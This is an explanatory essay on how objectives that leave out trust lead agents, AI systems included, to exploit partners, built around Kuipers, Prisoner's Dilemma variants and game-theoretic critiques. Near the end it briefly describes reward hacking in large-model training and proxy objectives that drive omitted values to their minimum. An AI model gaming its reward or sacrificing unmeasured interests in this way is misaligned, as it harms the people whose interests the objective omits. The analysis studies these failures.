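# Optimising simplified utility functions and the erosion of interpersonal and societal trust

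## Trust, cooperation and objectives: the basic ideas

Firms, public agencies and AI systems often make decisions by giving each possible outcome a number and choosing the action they expect to score highest. In *Trust and Cooperation* (2022), Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, argued that this method can harm a whole society when the numbers leave out trust. The highest-scoring action will then sometimes be for an agent (a person, company, piece of software or anything else that chooses actions to pursue goals) to take advantage of people who trust it. If enough agents choose this way, people grow wary of one another and cooperate less, and the society has fewer resources when trouble comes.

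In *AI and Society* (2023), a shorter essay for the magazine Communications of the ACM, Kuipers describes being glad of a bookshop owner who remembers past purchases and suggests a new book. The customer trusts the owner with a small amount of information relevant to their dealings. Kuipers sees no reason to trust data brokers, which pool such records from many sources and sell them, or the brokers' clients. To extend the essay's example, if the owner let software decide what to do with customer records, and its only goal was this month's income, it would sell them, because keeping them private brings in no money. The software would give no weight to the customers' trust, even though that trust produced the records. A customer who learned of the sale might stop talking to the owner about books, and might also say less in the next shop.

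### What trust consists of

Kuipers takes a definition of trust from Rousseau, Sitkin, Burt and colleagues, *Not so different after all* (1998), a review of how different disciplines use the word. It defines trust as a state of mind in which someone is willing to be vulnerable because they have "positive expectations of the intentions or behavior of another". Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, had given a similar definition. For them, trust is the willingness to be vulnerable to another party in the expectation that the party will do something important to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control that party. Colquitt, Scott and LePine (2007), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Trust Propensity*, note that both definitions include accepting vulnerability and having favourable expectations.

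Being vulnerable means having something to lose. Mayer and colleagues distinguish trust, which is the willingness to take a risk, from the act of taking it, such as lending a neighbour money. Safeguards reduce trust because they reduce vulnerability. A lender who holds the borrower's passport, for example, is relying mostly on the passport. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, the more someone monitors and constrains another person, the less, past some threshold, they can be said to trust that person.

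Trust requires a favourable expectation, so predictability alone is not enough. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a boss who always punishes whoever brings bad news. The boss is perfectly predictable, and for that reason nobody risks bringing any. A company that reliably takes whatever it can from its customers is predictable in the same way.

The word "another" in the definition also matters because, as Kuipers points out, it presupposes a decision-maker who could exploit the vulnerability but whom the truster expects not to do so. A climber counts on a rope to hold and on a partner to keep hold of it, but only the partner can choose to let go. Philosophers often draw this distinction by asking which reaction fits a failure, such as disappointment at a broken alarm clock or a sense of betrayal when a friend breaks a promise. It is less clear where AI systems belong. In Communications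 of the ACM in 2023, Kuipers put them with the rope "for the time being", but expected people to judge them more as they judge other humans once the systems had become more complex. The classification makes little difference to how exposed the user is, but it affects who deserves the blame, because if a system is like the rope, the people who chose its objective deserve all of it.

### Trustworthiness and cooperation

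Trust is an attitude that one party has towards another, while trustworthiness is a property of the trusted party, roughly that they don't exploit the vulnerability others accept. Mayer and colleagues divide trustworthiness into three factors. Ability means the skills needed in a particular domain, so an excellent technician may still lack the skills to deal with an important customer. Benevolence is the extent to which the truster believes the other party wants to do them good, aside from any profit motive. Integrity is the truster's perception that the other party keeps to principles the truster finds acceptable.

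Their running example is an employee looking for a mentor. A senior colleague may know the firm thoroughly and have a spotless reputation but have no particular attachment to this employee. The employee might not confess a mistake to such a person, because the colleague might use the information to help the company at the employee's expense. A kind mentor who lacks ability is no safer, since bad advice can also damage a career.

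Colquitt and colleagues sort the factors into a "can-do" side, which is ability, and a "will-do" side, which is benevolence and integrity. More data or better engineering makes an agent with a narrow objective more able, but does not in itself make it more benevolent. Mayer and colleagues argue that a party devoted to profit at all costs is following a principle, but the truster will not see it as having integrity unless they accept that principle.

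Trust does not always match trustworthiness, so a fall in trust is not always a loss. People who stop trusting a swindler have corrected a mistake. Kuipers regards both too much trust and too little as dangers, and Lewis and Weigert (1985), in *Trust as a Social Reality*, report that political scientists consider some distrust of officeholders useful to democracy. The harm that Kuipers has in mind therefore occurs only if agents have become less worthy of trust, or if people who have been exploited have begun to withhold trust from others who would have treated them well.

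Cooperation is a third thing again. Kuipers defines it as two or more agents acting together for a common purpose or benefit; its opposite, defection, means taking a private gain at the partners' expense. Cooperation usually exposes each partner to the chance that another will contribute too little or take too much, and from this Kuipers concludes that voluntary cooperation requires trust. Mayer and colleagues disagree, at least on the surface. Two employees who distrust each other may work together smoothly because a powerful manager would punish either one for cheating. The social scientists Karen Cook, Russell Hardin and Margaret Levi went as far as to title a 2005 book *Cooperation Without Trust?*

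Kuipers has an answer to each. In the case of the manager, the threat of punishment has removed the vulnerability, so the cooperation is coerced. Cook, Hardin and Levi use a much more demanding idea of trust, in which the trusted party takes on the truster's interests as its own, and a good deal of ordinary cooperation falls short of that. Both replies are fair, but they depend largely on how trust is defined. If accepting vulnerability to a partner counts as trust, then "cooperation needs trust" is close to a truism, and we can't use it to estimate how much cooperation a society would lose if trust fell by a given amount. Contracts, inspections and penalties might make up for some of the loss, at a cost. Finding out how much requires measuring trust and cooperation separately, which researchers have not always done. Colquitt and colleagues note that some have used cooperative choices in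 a laboratory game as their measure of trust.

### A friend, other drivers and a bank

Everything so far fits interpersonal trust, which is trust between people who know each other, such as trusting a friend to keep a secret. Social trust extends to people in general, including strangers. A driver who crosses a junction on a green light trusts unknown drivers to stop at the red one. Institutional trust is trust in organisations. A saver who leaves money in a bank trusts the bank and the rules that govern banks, without knowing anyone who works there.

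These kinds of trust have different bases. Lewis and Weigert, following the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, say that an emotional bond protects personal trust, because betrayal would hurt both sides. Trust in a system involves little such emotion and depends on the appearance that everything is in order. People buy a refrigerator from a salesperson they have never met because a company stands behind the warranty, and they sell a house to a stranger because the state will enforce the contract. Lewis and Weigert also expect trust in other people to decline as trust in common institutions erodes. They offer this as theory, without data, and it may hold only in some places. Any claim that "trust is eroding" should therefore specify who trusts whom, and to do what.

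Luhmann's theory explains why trust is valuable even when people have no joint project. In a study first published in 1968, now the first half of *Trust and Power* (2017), Luhmann described trust as a way of reducing complexity. The future contains far more possibilities than anyone can plan for, and a person who gave them all equal weight could not act. Trust lets people "prune the future", in Luhmann's phrase. Lewis and Weigert explain that to trust is to live as if certain possible futures will not occur, which takes much less time and effort than working out how likely each of them is.

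A driver at a green light trusts the cross-traffic to stop. Someone could run the red, so a sensible driver watches the cross-traffic a little, but does not stop to check each approaching car. Without that trust, every junction would be slow, even if nobody ever ran a light. Distrust also simplifies the future, because it makes suspicion and safeguards the default response. People who lose trust can therefore still act, but they have to take more precautions.

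### Utility functions and what they leave out

A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Actions seldom have certain results, so the agent weights the number for each outcome by the probability of that outcome and adds up the products. The total is the expected utility of the action:

EU(a) = Σ P(s | a) × U(s)

Here *a* is an action, *s* is a possible outcome, P(s | a) is the probability of that outcome given the action, and U(s) is its utility. Suppose the bookshop can order 100 copies of a new novel, with a 60% chance of a $500 profit and a 40% chance of a $300 loss. The expected profit is 0.6 × 500 − 0.4 × 300, or $180. An agent that maximises expected profit would therefore choose this order over a smaller one with a guaranteed profit of $90. Kuipers's fuller version of the rule also discounts future rewards, giving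 them less weight the later they arrive. This works against trust, because its benefits tend to come late.

Economists and AI researchers commonly call an agent rational if it chooses in this way. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that every consistent set of preferences has a utility function that represents it. But Kuipers points out that nobody can guarantee that the function written down for a problem captures what the person really prefers. The bookseller may care about regular customers and the shop's reputation in the town, while the software's utility function counts only income.

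A simplified utility function leaves out things that matter, such as trust or the welfare of others. A proxy objective is a measurable quantity that an agent optimises in place of what someone wants. For example, a firm might optimise clicks or approval ratings in place of customer satisfaction. Kuipers cites a health-care model, documented by Obermeyer and colleagues in 2019, that used the cost of a patient's treatment as a proxy for the severity of the disease. Because minority patients had historically received less treatment, and less costly treatment, for equally severe disease, the model rated their illnesses as milder than those of other patients with the same clinical evidence.

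Kuipers does not blame simplification itself, because no person or computer can reason about the world in full detail and every decision model has to leave nearly everything out. Astronomers who calculate orbits treat the Sun and each planet as a point mass. This leaves out every continent and ocean, but the calculated orbits are still accurate. To predict an eclipse, astronomers need a second model that gives the Sun, Earth and Moon sizes and shapes, because an eclipse depends on shadows. They can still use the first model to work out where the bodies will be. A simplification causes trouble when someone uses it outside the range where it holds. A model that ignores air resistance works well enough for a jump from a garage roof, but it cannot explain why a person leaving an aeroplane needs a parachute.

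Omitting trust from an objective does harm only where including it would have changed the choice. Kuipers's main example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two partners does better by betraying the other. His diagnosis is that "It is the model that is wrong, not the math", as quoted in *A Focus on Trust*, Dana Mackenzie's profile for Swarthmore College's magazine.

### From ethics to resources

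Kuipers links ethics, trust and cooperation in a causal chain. A society's ethics teaches its members how to be trustworthy and how to recognise trustworthiness in others. Trustworthy behaviour earns trust, which makes cooperation possible, and people who cooperate produce more than they could separately. Trust in social norms, such as stopping at red lights, also saves resources that people would otherwise use to guard against violations or repair the damage. The resources gained in these two ways help the society to survive and its members to thrive.

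The support for this chain comes mostly from anthropology and the study of cultural evolution. Some of the stronger evidence is a 2019 comparison of 60 societies by Oliver Scott Curry and colleagues, who searched ethnographic records for seven kinds of cooperative behaviour. They found these behaviours almost everywhere, and found that people uniformly approved of them. This is good evidence that moral codes favour cooperation, but weaker evidence that a society grows poorer when it loses trust, and it has no bearing on AI systems. The philosopher Allen Buchanan objects to Curry's further claim that morality is only a set of solutions to problems of cooperation. Kuipers can accept this objection, because the chain requires only that encouraging cooperation is one function of ethics. Kuipers also concedes that norms of dress and speech encourage discrimination against outsiders as well as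 helping members of a group to trust one another.

The relationships are probably also less tidy than the diagram suggests. Colquitt and colleagues pooled 132 samples from research on trust in leaders and co-workers, and found that trustworthiness predicted people's risk-taking and job performance even after controlling for trust. Emotional commitment to the organisation accounted for part of this association. An untrustworthy agent may therefore damage cooperation in ways that asking people about trust would not detect.

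The erosion argument runs this chain in reverse. An agent whose objective omits trust exploits someone, the victim and then others withdraw trust, cooperation falls, and resources shrink. Later sections test these links one at a time. Much depends on whether people other than the victim withdraw trust. If victims only avoid the agent that cheated them, its reputation suffers but the damage doesn't spread, and the agent may even learn that honesty is in its interest. Kuipers's larger conclusion holds only if exploitation is so common that avoidance no longer helps, or if people cheated by one agent come to trust everyone else less.

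## Why an objective that leaves out trust recommends betrayal

Kuipers uses the Prisoner's Dilemma to argue that an objective without trust leads to the exploitation of a partner, the first link in this chain. According to Hofstadter's *The Prisoner's Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation* (1983), Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood of the RAND Corporation discovered the game in 1950, and Albert Tucker wrote the first article on it. In the usual story, the police hold two accomplices in separate cells and offer each a deal for testifying. The version in Communications of the ACM replaces the prisoners with two partners who work together to earn rewards. Each chooses whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. In the table, the agent's reward comes first and the partner's second.

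| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Agent defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the partner cooperates, the agent gets 3 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If the partner defects, the agent gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. The agent gets more by defecting in both cases, so in game theory terms defection dominates cooperation. The partner is in the same position and defects too, so each gets 1, when each would have got 3 if both had cooperated. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by switching alone.

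The agent's opinion of its partner does affect how much it gains from defecting. Let p be the probability that the partner cooperates:

EU(cooperate) = 3p + 0 × (1 − p) = 3p

EU(defect) = 5p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 + 4p

Defecting is better by 1 + p, where p is the probability the agent assigns to its partner cooperating. The advantage is 1 when the agent is certain its partner will defect and 2 when it is certain its partner will cooperate, so good evidence that a partner is honest gives this agent a stronger reason to betray them. The agent need not wish anyone harm. When it betrays a cooperative partner, it gains 2 and the partner loses 3, but its utility function leaves out the partner's loss.

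*Trust and Cooperation* keeps the prison story, in which cooperating means refusing to testify against the other prisoner. The numbers are years in prison, so lower is better.

| | Partner stays silent | Partner testifies |
|---|---|---|
| Agent stays silent | 1, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Agent testifies | 0, 4 | 3, 3 |

Testifying saves the agent one year whatever the other prisoner does. Both testify, and each serves three years instead of one.

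### Adding a term for trustworthiness

Many people see the game as an unavoidable conflict between individual and collective welfare. Kuipers thinks the utility function is at fault. If it counts only the player's own gain, the essay in Communications of the ACM argues, "there is no way to reason about trust or trustworthiness". Kuipers's remedy is to add a reward for cooperating and a penalty for defecting. Call the size of both t. The agent's own payoffs are then:

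| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 + t | t |
| Agent defects | 5 − t | 1 − t |

When the partner cooperates, cooperating is better if 3 + t > 5 − t, which means t > 1. When the partner defects, cooperating is better if t > 1 − t, which means t > 0.5. Cooperation therefore dominates when t > 1. In the prison game, defecting saves exactly one year in either case, so cooperation dominates when t > 0.5. *Trust and Cooperation* sets t at 1, well above that threshold.

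The same value, t = 1, does not work as well in the 2023 game. If the partner cooperates, the agent gets 4 whether it cooperates or defects, so it has no reason to prefer either honesty or betrayal. Kuipers admits in the later essay that the remedy is "not robust to the choice of reward and penalty values".

Values of t between 0.5 and 1 are worse than that admission suggests, because the agent then defects against cooperative partners while cooperating with those who defect. At t = 0.75, for example, it gets 3.75 for cooperating with a cooperative partner and 4.25 for defecting. Against a partner who defects, it gets 0.75 for cooperating and 0.25 for defecting. Including trust in the objective but giving it too little weight therefore does not make the agent any more honest with the partners who deserve it.

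The right value of t also depends on the stakes, because t has to exceed half of the most the agent could gain by defecting. If every reward in the 2023 table were ten times larger, t would have to be above 10. An agent with t fixed at 1.5 would defect in that larger game, though not in the original, so its designer would need to know in advance the most the agent could ever gain by defecting. Outside a game, someone would also have to judge when the agent has earned its reward, and the agent might do better by only appearing trustworthy.

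Once t is large enough, the agent cooperates even with a partner who is certain to defect, so it is trustworthy but has no need to judge whether anyone else is. A penalty that applies only to betraying a cooperative partner would fit Kuipers's account of trust better. If that penalty is 3 and there is no other trust term, defecting against a cooperator yields 2, which is less than the 3 for cooperating, but defecting against a defector still yields 1, which is more than 0. The agent should then cooperate if 3p > 2p + (1 − p), which means it thinks the partner is more likely than not to cooperate. Economists call this an assurance game. Two such agents can settle into mutual cooperation or mutual defection, depending on whether they trust each other.

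### Does the new term solve the game or change it?

Many game theorists, most emphatically the economist Ken Binmore, would say that none of this solves the Prisoner's Dilemma. In *Game Theory* (2007), Binmore explains that the payoffs in a game are supposed to reflect everything that affects a player's choices, including any concern for other people. A player who would not defect on learning that the other was going to cooperate is therefore not in a Prisoner's Dilemma, whatever story accompanies the payoff table. Adding t produces a different game with a different answer. Binmore sees no paradox in the original game, where the payoffs favour defection, and compares searching for a solution to wondering why people drown when thrown into Lake Michigan with their feet in concrete. In *Why all the fuss?* (2015), Binmore calls the analysis trivial and asks why some scholars feel such a need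 to deny it.

Binmore treats payoffs as a record of what a player would choose, an approach economists call revealed preference. Hausman (2015), in *Taking the Prisoner's Dilemma seriously*, rejects this approach. The payoff table represents each player as preferring that the other cooperate, but no player chooses what the other does, so no choice could reveal that preference. Hausman instead takes payoffs to represent a player's "total subjective comparative evaluations", states of mind that help explain choices. This is a good objection to revealed preference, but it does not help Kuipers's argument, because if the evaluation is total, the payoffs already include any concern a player has for being trustworthy.

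Kuipers anticipates the complaint that the revised table no longer represents the Prisoner's Dilemma, and replies in *Trust and Cooperation* that "this is exactly the point". If maximising utility leads to an outcome obviously worse than the alternatives, the model is probably wrong and needs changing.

Both sides accept that a person who cares enough about being trustworthy is not in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Much of their remaining disagreement disappears once it is clear where the payoffs come from. A person has preferences before anyone writes them down, and an analyst who records only the years in prison may describe those preferences badly. With software, the designer writes the utility function. Binmore is right that changing the function changes the game, but for a designer that is a reason to change it.

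However, Kuipers goes too far in concluding, in the Communications of the ACM essay, that a bad outcome means the model "must be incorrect". The bookshop software, for example, counts only this month's income, so a table of monthly income describes it perfectly and correctly predicts that it will sell the customers' records. The bookseller has no reason to correct the table, but does need to give the software a different objective.

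Kuipers also considers critics who want utilities to include only "objective" quantities such as money or jail time. He replies in *Trust and Cooperation* that good poker players can't win by looking at the cards alone, and must also judge their opponents' character, such as their willingness to bluff. But a poker player uses an opponent's character to estimate probabilities and still values only the chips, so the example doesn't show that utilities should include anything else. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, better estimates of the partner's character change p, but defection is best for every value of p. For cooperation to become the best choice, the agent has to care more about its own conduct or about the partner.

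### Playing the game more than once

A selfish agent might still cooperate if it expects to meet the same partner again. Suppose both players follow a strategy known as grim trigger: cooperate until the other defects, and then defect forever. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of one unit of reward in the next round. It can represent impatience, the chance that there will be a next round, or both. An agent that always cooperates receives

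3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ)

An agent that defects now gets 5 once and 1 in every later round:

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ / (1 − δ)

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.5. If players do not discount the future for any other reason, an even chance of another round is enough. With the prison terms, the threshold is only one third.

This calculation has no trust term. *Game Theory* suggests that ideas such as trust and reputation emerge when people try to make sense of arrangements like this one. Binmore's example is an antiques dealer who trusted a shop owner to sell goods on commission, and who told a newspaper, "The ones who betray you, bye-bye." On this view, the bookshop's software would not need a trust term if it counted next year's sales as well as this month's.

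Kuipers considers such results fragile. *Trust and Cooperation* objects that they differ between finite and infinite sequences of games, and that the mathematics is manageable only if the players keep repeating the same game. The later essay adds that the results rely on implausible assumptions about what agents can remember and work out.

Suppose two partners know they will play the Prisoner's Dilemma once a day from Monday to Friday and then never meet again. On Friday they have no future to protect, so both defect. On Thursday they know both will defect on Friday whatever they do, so they defect then too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier day. Binmore answers that real relationships rarely have a last day that everyone knows in advance. Even when there is one, people often cooperate for a while. *Returns-Based Beliefs and The Prisoner's Dilemma* gives reputation-building and altruism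 as the leading theoretical explanations.

A more serious problem for the cases that concern Kuipers is that victims may not find out. Suppose a partner notices a defection with probability m, and a defection that goes unnoticed has no later consequences. The condition for cooperation becomes

δ ≥ 1 / (1 + m)

If the partner always notices a betrayal, the threshold is 0.5 as before. If the partner notices one time in ten, the threshold rises to about 0.91. A customer seldom learns which shop sold their details, so a shop could value the future quite highly and still find betrayal profitable. Binmore concedes that while small bands of hunter-gatherers could presumably see what everyone was doing, people in a big city can't detect and punish enough of the cheating, and that game theorists have made little progress on the problem.

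Repetition makes cooperation possible but not inevitable, since two players who defect in every round are also in equilibrium. By the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players who can see each other's deviations could sustain a very wide range of outcomes. In Robert Axelrod's computer tournament, the most successful program was tit for tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. Binmore's *Game Theory* points out that when Axelrod simulated evolution among 63 programs, six survived, and tit for tat made up only a little over a sixth of the final population. Nastier programs do better if a steady trickle of exploitable players enters the simulation. Binmore still accepts Axelrod's broader finding that evolution is likely to produce cooperation of some kind.

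Kuipers is right that repetition guarantees nothing, but the trust term is fragile too, and it gives no reason to dismiss repeated games altogether. They explain a good deal of honest behaviour among people who mostly care about themselves. They also help identify when an agent with no trust term is most dangerous: when dealings are anonymous or final, when betrayal is hard to see, and when the agent puts little weight on the future.

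### Selfishness or simplicity

Kuipers describes the utility function in the Prisoner's Dilemma as oversimplified, but it is also selfish, and that may be the real problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* mentions an interpretation in which defecting always benefits the player who does it and cooperating always benefits the other player. Kuipers's 2023 numbers fit this interpretation. When an agent cooperates, either it loses 1 and its partner gains 4, or it loses 2 and its partner gains 3.

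Suppose the agent adds its partner's reward to its own, multiplied by a weight w. If the partner cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 + 3w to the agent and defecting is worth 5, so it cooperates when w is above two thirds. If the partner defects, cooperating is worth 5w and defecting is worth 1 + w, so it cooperates when w is above one quarter. An agent that gives both rewards equal weight therefore always cooperates, although its utility function is just the sum of the two rewards, with no term for trust or trustworthiness. *Game Theory* also states that players who maximise the sum of payoffs can cooperate even in a single game. Kuipers notes in the 2023 essay that game theory allows such utilities, but that people seldom use them.

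This is a strong objection to blaming simplicity as such, but it doesn't show that leaving out trust is harmless, because an unselfish agent can also betray people. If the reward for one-sided defection rises from 5 to 7 and the other rewards stay the same, the game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma, but betraying a cooperative partner now produces a total of 7, compared with 6 for mutual cooperation. An agent that maximises the total will betray the partner, because it gains 4 and the partner loses only 3. If the partner then becomes wary and the two miss opportunities worth more than 1 in total, the betrayal has reduced the total that the agent was trying to maximise. An objective that adds up only the rewards from this round leaves out that loss. General theorems about incomplete objectives also do not require the agent to be selfish.

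An objective can recommend betrayal because it is selfish or because it leaves out trust. Adding concern for the partner solves the problem in the original 2023 game, but not in a game where the main damage is to how the partner or other people will behave later. Kuipers does not separate the two causes, and sees a similar fault in Milton Friedman's doctrine that firms should pursue only profit, which is selfish and also leaves out trust.

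Kuipers's other main example leaves out yet another thing, an action. In the Moral Machine, an online survey by Awad and colleagues (2018), participants choose whether a self-driving car should hit several pedestrians or crash into a barrier and kill its passengers. *Trust and Cooperation* objects that the scenario begins too late, because a careful driver would have slowed down earlier, when the road narrowed. The remedy is to include that earlier decision. A trust term would not help a car that had already run out of good choices. "Oversimplified" therefore covers several different mistakes, and adding a value to the utility function corrects only some of them.

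### Sen, Gauthier and Hollis

In *Rational Fools*, Amartya Sen (1977) criticised the assumption in economic theory that people pursue their own interest in every act. He thought the important question was whether people actually behave this way, and did not much care whether economists called it rational.

Sen distinguished sympathy from commitment. Sympathy means being upset by another person's suffering, so that helping them makes you feel better. Commitment means helping because you think you should, even though you expect to be worse off than if you had done something else. A weight such as w can easily represent sympathy, but commitment is harder to represent because the person knowingly passes over the option that is best for their own welfare. Economists usually use one ranking of outcomes to represent both what benefits a person and what the person will choose. Sen's "rational fool"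 is someone who really does have only that one ranking. In a comic example, a stranger asks a local the way to the railway station. The local points to the post office instead and asks the stranger to post a letter on the way. The stranger agrees, intending to open the envelope and check for anything valuable.

*Rational Fools* proposes replacing the single ranking with meta-rankings, which are rankings of rankings. A player in the Prisoner's Dilemma might rank outcomes by personal reward but judge it better to act on a ranking that puts keeping faith first. If both players act on that second ranking, both end up better off even by their original rankings. This idea casts doubt on Kuipers's remedy, because a number such as t makes trustworthiness one more good that the agent trades against others, and a large enough reward will always outweigh it. Commitment, as Sen describes it, need not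 give way like that. Engineers might get closer to it with a rule that forbids certain betrayals outright, although someone would then have to specify which ones.

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier tried to derive cooperation from self-interest by comparing two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser always takes the action with the highest expected utility. A constrained maximiser cooperates with people it expects to cooperate in return, provided this leaves it better off than if nobody cooperated, and otherwise defects. If people can recognise each other's dispositions, constrained maximisers get 3 from one another, while straightforward maximisers get 1 from everybody. A self-interested person would therefore choose to be a constrained maximiser.

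Recognition does not have to be perfect. Suppose a share r of the population are constrained maximisers. Two of them recognise each other and cooperate with probability p, and otherwise both defect. With probability q, a constrained maximiser mistakes a straightforward one for its own kind and gets exploited. With Kuipers's 2023 payoffs, the average rewards are:

Constrained: 1 + 2rp − (1 − r)q

Straightforward: 1 + 4rq

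The constrained type does better when p/q is greater than (1 + 3r)/(2r), where r is its share of the population, p is how often its members recognise each other, and q is how often others fool them. If half the population is constrained, p/q must be above 2.5. If only a tenth is constrained, it must be above 6.5. This kind of honesty therefore works best where it is already common, and an influx of convincing cheats could make it a losing strategy.

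Binmore gives the name "transparent disposition fallacy" to the argument that rational people can commit themselves to cooperating and let others see that they have. *Game Theory* objects that rational people may not be able to bind themselves in advance, and that others cannot reliably read their intentions, since actors and poker players make a living by disguising theirs. Binmore (2006), in *Why do people cooperate?*, adds that newspapers often report successful deceit. Even if dispositions were visible, players would be choosing dispositions, which is a different game from the Prisoner's Dilemma. Gauthier (2015), in *How I learned to stop worrying and love the Prisoner's Dilemma*, agrees that defecting is the maximising choice whatever the other person does, but denies that this makes it the rational one.

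For an agent designed by somebody else, this dispute matters less than whether partners can tell what kind of agent it is. Kuipers (2020), in *Perspectives on Ethics of AI*, describes work by Vincent Conitzer and colleagues in which a robot signals trustworthy intentions by making a move that is not in its immediate interest. The other player should take this as an offer to cooperate. A cheat might copy the signal if it would lose less by sending it than it could gain by exploiting the response, so the signal has to require a large enough sacrifice to deter cheats.

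In *Trust within Reason* (1998), Martin Hollis imagines Adam and Eve walking along a trail with six pubs, taking turns to decide whether to stop or go on. Both would rather stop at one of the later pubs than at the first. But whoever chooses near the end would do better by stopping just short of the last pub. The other walker can foresee this and should stop one pub sooner. The same reasoning applies at each earlier pub, so two perfectly rational walkers stop at the first. Hollis concluded that people who reason only about how to satisfy their own preferences cannot trust each other in such cases, however well they understand one another. They can predict what the other will do, but cannot expect anything *of* the other in the moral sense, as one expects a friend to keep a promise.

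Hollis proposed a different idea of reason, in which people think of themselves as members of a group and ask what "we" should do. Like blood donors, they accept obligations to the group without counting on each person they help to return the favour. Kuipers, by contrast, keeps the individual who maximises utility but changes what that individual values. This is easier to program, but an agent that receives points for cooperating may still lack the outlook that Hollis thought trust required. Hollis's account, however, gives little guidance on when an agent should regard a stranger as one of "us".

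### From the payoff table to real agents

The calculation shows that an agent will choose betrayal if it maximises its expected utility, betrayal has a higher payoff than honesty, and neither its utility function nor the later consequences it takes into account offset the difference. Whether real people, firms and AI systems meet these conditions is an empirical question. Northcott and Alexandrova's *Prisoner’s Dilemma doesn’t explain much* sets out one common view of how a game can explain an event. On this view, an investigator must identify the agents' circumstances, beliefs and desires, work out what it would be rational to do, and then assume that the agents were in fact rational, so a story that merely resembles the payoff table is not enough.

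People only partly meet the conditions. In *Perspectives on Ethics of AI*, Kuipers observes that people who play such games tend to avoid the Nash equilibrium and do better as a result. Binmore agrees that somewhat more than half of players cooperate the first time. But in the many experiments where people could contribute money to a common pot, about 90% contributed nothing once they'd had time to learn. Binmore thinks newcomers follow a norm from ordinary life, where others would punish them for cheating. When the anthropologist Jean Ensminger brought such a game to the Orma of East Africa, for instance, her research assistants immediately identified it with *harambee*, their custom of collecting money for village projects such as schools. Ensminger suggests that the players gave generously because villagers strictly enforce contributions to the real collections.

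The partner's identity can matter too. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* compares 600 people in Japan with 604 in the United States. Each played a single round of a trust game or the Prisoner's Dilemma with either a person or an AI agent. The American participants cooperated less with AI agents than with people, while the Japanese participants cooperated equally with both. Players who cared only about points would have defected in the Prisoner's Dilemma against either partner, so at least some players cared about something else.

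Software designed to maximise income may fit the conditions better than any person, but not every AI system works like this. A system trained on an objective may not calculate expected utility each time it acts. In that case, the table shows which behaviour the training rewards, and only tests can show whether the system has learned it.

The symmetry of the game is misleading as well. When two maximisers meet, both defect and nobody's trust is exploited. Betrayal happens only when a maximiser meets someone who cooperates. In many dealings with firms or machines, only the customer risks betrayal, and *Game Theory* describes a simpler game that fits these cases better. Alice can provide a service before Bob pays. If she does and he pays, she gets 2 and he gets 1. If he keeps the money, she gets 0 and he gets 2. If she refuses, she gets 1 and he gets nothing. In a single round, Bob would keep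 the money, so Alice refuses, and both end up worse off than if she had provided the service and he had paid. Binmore notes that filling stations increasingly ask drivers to pay before they fill up.

An agent like Bob therefore profits only as long as people like Alice keep taking the risk. In the 2023 game, a defector earns an average of 1 + 4p, where p is now the share of partners who cooperate, so its income falls from 5 towards 1 as trust disappears. A single large exploiter might notice this and hold back. When there are many exploiters, each keeps the whole gain from its own betrayals but bears only a small part of the loss from lowering p. *Trust and Cooperation* calls this a tragedy of the commons, and quotes a 2021 article by Michael Cusumano that describes users' trust in an open Internet as such a shared resource.

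## What optimisation does to whatever the objective omits

The agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma has only two actions, which limits the damage an objective without trust can do in each round. Firms and AI systems have far more options. Some improve the agent's score on its objective by using up something the objective omits, and an agent that searches harder will find more of them.

### Goodhart's law

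In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The better-known, shorter version is that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts these failures into four types.

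- Regressional: every imperfect measure contains some error, so choosing the highest scores also selects for error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone.
- Extremal: a relationship that holds over the usual range fails outside it. A wind gauge may read too low in winds beyond its design limit, so its readings no longer match the damage.
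- Causal: someone changes the measure without affecting the goal, like a teacher who raises pupils' marks without teaching them anything.
- Adversarial: other people respond to the measure with aims of their own. In a story about colonial India that may not be true, the British authorities paid for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect the money.

The extremal type is common in AI training. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), strong optimisation pushes a model towards outputs unlike those its evaluator learned from, and the scores for these outputs depend mostly on superficial signs of quality.

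How much harm this does depends partly on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) treats a score as the true value plus an error. If the errors follow a bell curve, Goodhart's law is weak, and choosing the highest scores does less good than the scores indicate. If very large errors are more common than very large true values, the highest scores are mostly due to error, and among them a higher score can go with a lower true value.

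### A model with attributes missing

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study objectives that are wrong because they are incomplete. In their model, a human cares about L attributes of the world and prefers more of each. The human can't list them all, so the robot gets a proxy objective that includes only J of them, where J < L. Every attribute uses resources, and once the robot has used all that are available, it can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The robot changes the world gradually until the proxy is as high as possible.

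If this process converges, every attribute the proxy omits ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could raise its score by lowering that attribute slightly and spending the freed resources on an attribute the proxy includes, so the process would not have converged. The robot lowers the omitted attribute only to free those resources, since lowering it does not itself raise the score.

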